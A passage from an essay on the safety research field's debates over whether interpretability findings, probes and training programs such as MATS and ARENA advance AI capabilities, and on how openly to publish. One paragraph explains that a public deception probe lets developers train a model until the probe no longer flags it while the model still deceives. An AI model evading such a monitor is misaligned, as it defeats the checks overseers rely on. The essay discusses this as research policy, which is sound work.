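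Nanda also wanted the field's culture to prize understanding, and worried about researchers gaining status by making models better. The pragmatic turn makes that culture harder to maintain. Google DeepMind's team now recommends that researchers measure their progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a hidden goal trained into a model. These are safety tasks, and the measurements stop researchers from fooling themselves. But a newcomer who learns to improve a score on a safety task also learns much of what it takes to improve one on a commercial task.

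### The publishing ladder

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed matching the audience for completed work to the risk. They described four options, each with more readers than the last: sending a private document to a few trusted people, posting on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum (a related site for alignment research), putting a paper on a preprint server, or submitting it to a conference. Among public venues, the forums have the highest proportion of readers who care about alignment. Most readers at a conference care more about improving models.

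The reasoning is that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small group of researchers working on similar problems, and the first two steps reach many of them. The later steps mainly add academic credit, attention from potential recruits and criticism from outsiders. A researcher with a risky result can therefore stop early and keep much of the benefit.

The decision to publish is easiest when the finding is a new circuit in a small model. Suppose a newcomer works out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to close a quotation. Hobbhahn and Chan rate further examples of an established type of finding as very low risk. GPT-2 small and all its successors can already close quotations, so a capability team could do little with the explanation. The newcomer can submit the work to a conference, where reviewers may notice mistakes that friends missed.

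The risk of publishing a new probe is harder to judge. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that detection methods such as probes carried less risk than basic insights, because such methods usually have no major implications. Since then, Goodfire has used probes in training to provide rewards that take little compute, with prompts from a fellowship project that had aimed only to flag invented details. The risk now depends on what the probe measures. A probe that predicts whether a program will run correctly could provide such a reward for coding, so its author should consult an experienced researcher before posting it.

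Publishing a probe for deception raises a different concern, which Hobbhahn and Chan compare to leaking a test. Once the details are public, a developer can train a model until the probe no longer flags it, and the model may still deceive in ways nobody thought to test for. They recommend keeping some safety tests private. The newcomer could publish the method but share part of the test data only with people who audit models.

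Suppose the newcomer finds a way to start training with induction heads already in place, and this saves 5% of the computing power. The result explains little about models and directly helps anyone who trains them, so it fails Nanda's test and should stay in a private document. Casper would probably say that the newcomer should have picked another project. Safety research would lose almost nothing if the result were withheld, but the newcomer would lose a paper that could lead to a job. The harm prevented may also be small, because many improvements in small models disappear in larger ones. A rule against publishing such results will be hard to maintain unless newcomers are rewarded in some other way, because the least established people would have to give up their best credentials for an uncertain benefit.

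There might be an exception if the same method also made the trained model easier to understand. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a world with more efficient and more interpretable models could be better than one where the same gains came from scale and trial and error. But they doubted the models would stay interpretable, since other developers would soon modify the design by trial and error.

The ladder has drawbacks beyond its effect on the author's career. A small circle of trusted readers usually excludes newcomers, the people the training programs exist to help. Work released at one step can also reach more people than planned. Some of Nanda's own work, on how a small network learns arithmetic, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. The ladder would also have held back important work. A cautious team in 2022 would probably have classed induction heads as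 a basic insight and not published the paper. That might have delayed H3, but it would also have deprived programs like ARENA and REMIX of one of their standard lessons.

### Research closed to outsiders

Soares wanted to extend the circle of trusted readers to whole organizations. These organizations would share their findings freely with one another, keep them from everyone else, and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. In his answer to Hobbhahn and Chan, he said that if he had magical powers of coordination, this commitment would last until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He did not ask the field to adopt this secrecy immediately, because he thought the field needed to grow and secrecy would slow its growth. He also considered it far more urgent to stop people publishing direct capability research.

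Such a network could stop an outside group from building on a finding the way H3's designers did, but it would need institutions that didn't exist in 2023. Bushnaq suggested confidentiality agreements, some based only on honor, and wanted the field to develop the habit early because starting at a critical moment would waste time. A commenter on Soares's essay added lists of trusted people, standard security levels and a forum off the public internet, and expected these measures to make research less efficient.

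Another commenter thought that people underestimate this loss because they picture interpretability as a theory that needs one great insight. Much of it is software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. The commenter compared two possible worlds five years later. In one, public tools let everyone look inside their models, and capabilities are six months ahead of where they would have been without them. In the other, neither capabilities nor anyone's ability to look inside models has gained anything. The commenter preferred the first world, which is reasonable if developers use the tools to find dangerous behavior, but less so if they mostly use them to improve their products.

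Closed research also can't make a frontier lab's models safer if its findings never leave the network. But if the network shares them with the lab, the lab's capability researchers may learn of them too, because a commitment by the safety team doesn't bind the rest of the company.

Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay disagreed about how freely interpretability researchers choose their work at Anthropic, which one commenter called the biggest publisher of interpretability research. One thought the researchers were under pressure to produce work that would excite their colleagues, and that better models excited those colleagues most. Another expected the team to have nearly complete freedom in choosing its research. Neither offered evidence from inside the company.

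The secrecy that has developed since then is close to the opposite of what Soares proposed. When Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI, their findings go primarily to OpenAI, and outsiders will see only some of them. This arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives findings to a company that builds frontier models while withholding some of them from independent safety researchers.

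Another risk is that only cautious people would comply. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that if cautious people slow down or stop publishing, the fastest progress will come from teams that share everything and believe capable systems will turn out aligned on their own.

### Selecting applicants and limiting pay

The remaining safeguards concern who is trained. ARENA and MATS both try to choose applicants who care about reducing the risks from AI. This can reduce the number of graduates who take capability jobs, but it doesn't stop a well-motivated fellow from publishing an idea that advances capabilities. Selection is also imperfect. Anyone can learn the standard arguments from a reading list, and the MATS fellows whom mentors rated low for motivation had passed the selection.

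Strict selection can exclude the people who would do the most good by changing fields. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, who taught students at the University of Melbourne, had colleagues who published many capability papers and would keep publishing regardless. The commenter expected them to take up interpretability if it was interesting or prestigious, and to prefer topics that served both safety and capabilities. That would still be an improvement on their current work. A program that admits only committed applicants would turn such people away, even though each one who switched would add to safety research and leave capability research.

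Low stipends are a cruder filter. Kidd defended them in 2023 as a way to put off people who mainly wanted a job at a lab. Suppose a fellow gives up $20,000 of income over the 12 weeks and then gets a junior post at a frontier lab for $350,000 a year. At about $6,700 a week, the fellow earns the money back in three weeks. Low pay is unlikely to discourage someone who sees the program as a route to a lab. It is more likely to discourage people with children, debts or no savings, whatever their motives.

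Limiting what the courses teach would prevent even less. ARENA's interpretability lessons use published results, which a motivated person can study alone. The parts most useful to a capability team, such as reinforcement learning and building a transformer, are ordinary machine learning. A safety researcher who hadn't learned them would struggle to study a modern model.

### What to tell beginners

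Hobbhahn and Chan wrote partly for newcomers who hesitate to start because they fear their project might be dangerous. They advised these newcomers not to worry too much about an unmentored first project, and to ask someone more senior if there seems to be a real cause for concern. Nanda said more bluntly that such a project probably won't produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities, so beginners should concentrate on learning and on finding out whether they enjoy the work. He often met people who were very stressed about the question, and he thought the stress did only harm.

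The advice is sound for beginners. One who spends a month deciding whether to publish a small circuit loses that month without preventing any spillover. The advice applies less well to mentored fellowships. Jasmine Shone's work on neurons, which came from one, challenges assumptions that have guided the field for years. Fellows at that level do need to think about whether to publish, but they can ask their mentors. Coding agents may bring beginners closer to this level, because people with little experience can now run many more experiments than in 2023.

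Material published to attract beginners also reaches other readers. James Payor, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments to making interpretability prestigious quickly. He argued that if the prestige comes from people who work on capabilities, they will give most of it to work that helps them, and he called this "drinking from a poisoned well". He admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, which includes the induction-head paper, but thought publishing it had probably done harm. Another participant, probably Nanda, answered that such research might draw many people into excellent work relevant to alignment, which would be a huge benefit. Payor replied that it had also inspired Hyena, and preferred to recruit through workshops where the organizers choose whom to invite.

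Neither of them gave figures for how many people had gone each way. Two other commenters tried to settle a related question with a bet about Chris Olah's interpretability articles, which often appear on the reading lists of machine learning courses. One offered even odds that a survey of good engineers would put none of these articles among the ten most useful things to read. The other thought the articles helped people become better engineers but wanted two-to-one odds before betting that any would make the top ten, and they did not run the survey.

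Invitation-only workshops would reduce the risk that Payor described, but they favor people who already know somebody in the field. A student in a city without an AI safety group is more likely to discover interpretability through a public article or a free course. The case for sharing introductory material openly seems clearly stronger than the case for restricting it. Capability engineers can learn the basics elsewhere, so another tutorial helps them little, but it may lead a newcomer to a career. The case for openness is weaker for new results about how frontier models work, because capability engineers are the readers best placed to use them.

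### What the programs and their funder do now

Ryan Kidd of MATS regards all safety work as fundamentally capability work and doubts that anyone can keep the two separate. On that view, even a perfectly closed network would raise capabilities if it succeeded, because companies would deploy the safer systems more widely. A commenter on Soares's essay similarly argued that the ability to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability.

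Kidd's argument counts against any rule that safety research must have no capability use, and Nanda also thought "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. But the argument doesn't show that all projects are equally risky. Research on a circuit in GPT-2 small carries some risk, but far less than research on a method that halves the cost of training, and a researcher can still choose between them.

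The programs mostly focus on people rather than papers. They select applicants, and MATS also follows its alumni's careers, but they don't discourage publication. Nanda describes the typical result of his MATS stream as a paper at a leading machine learning venue, the most prominent form of publication. This is consistent with his view that the field should choose its research carefully and then publish it.

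The Coefficient Giving staff member who argued for funding such work expected thoughtful efforts to do more good than harm, but the programs must decide what counts as thoughtful. When a fellow has a risky result, the practical safeguard is therefore usually the mentor's judgment. Many mentors are well qualified to judge, but those at frontier labs have an employer that would benefit from the result.
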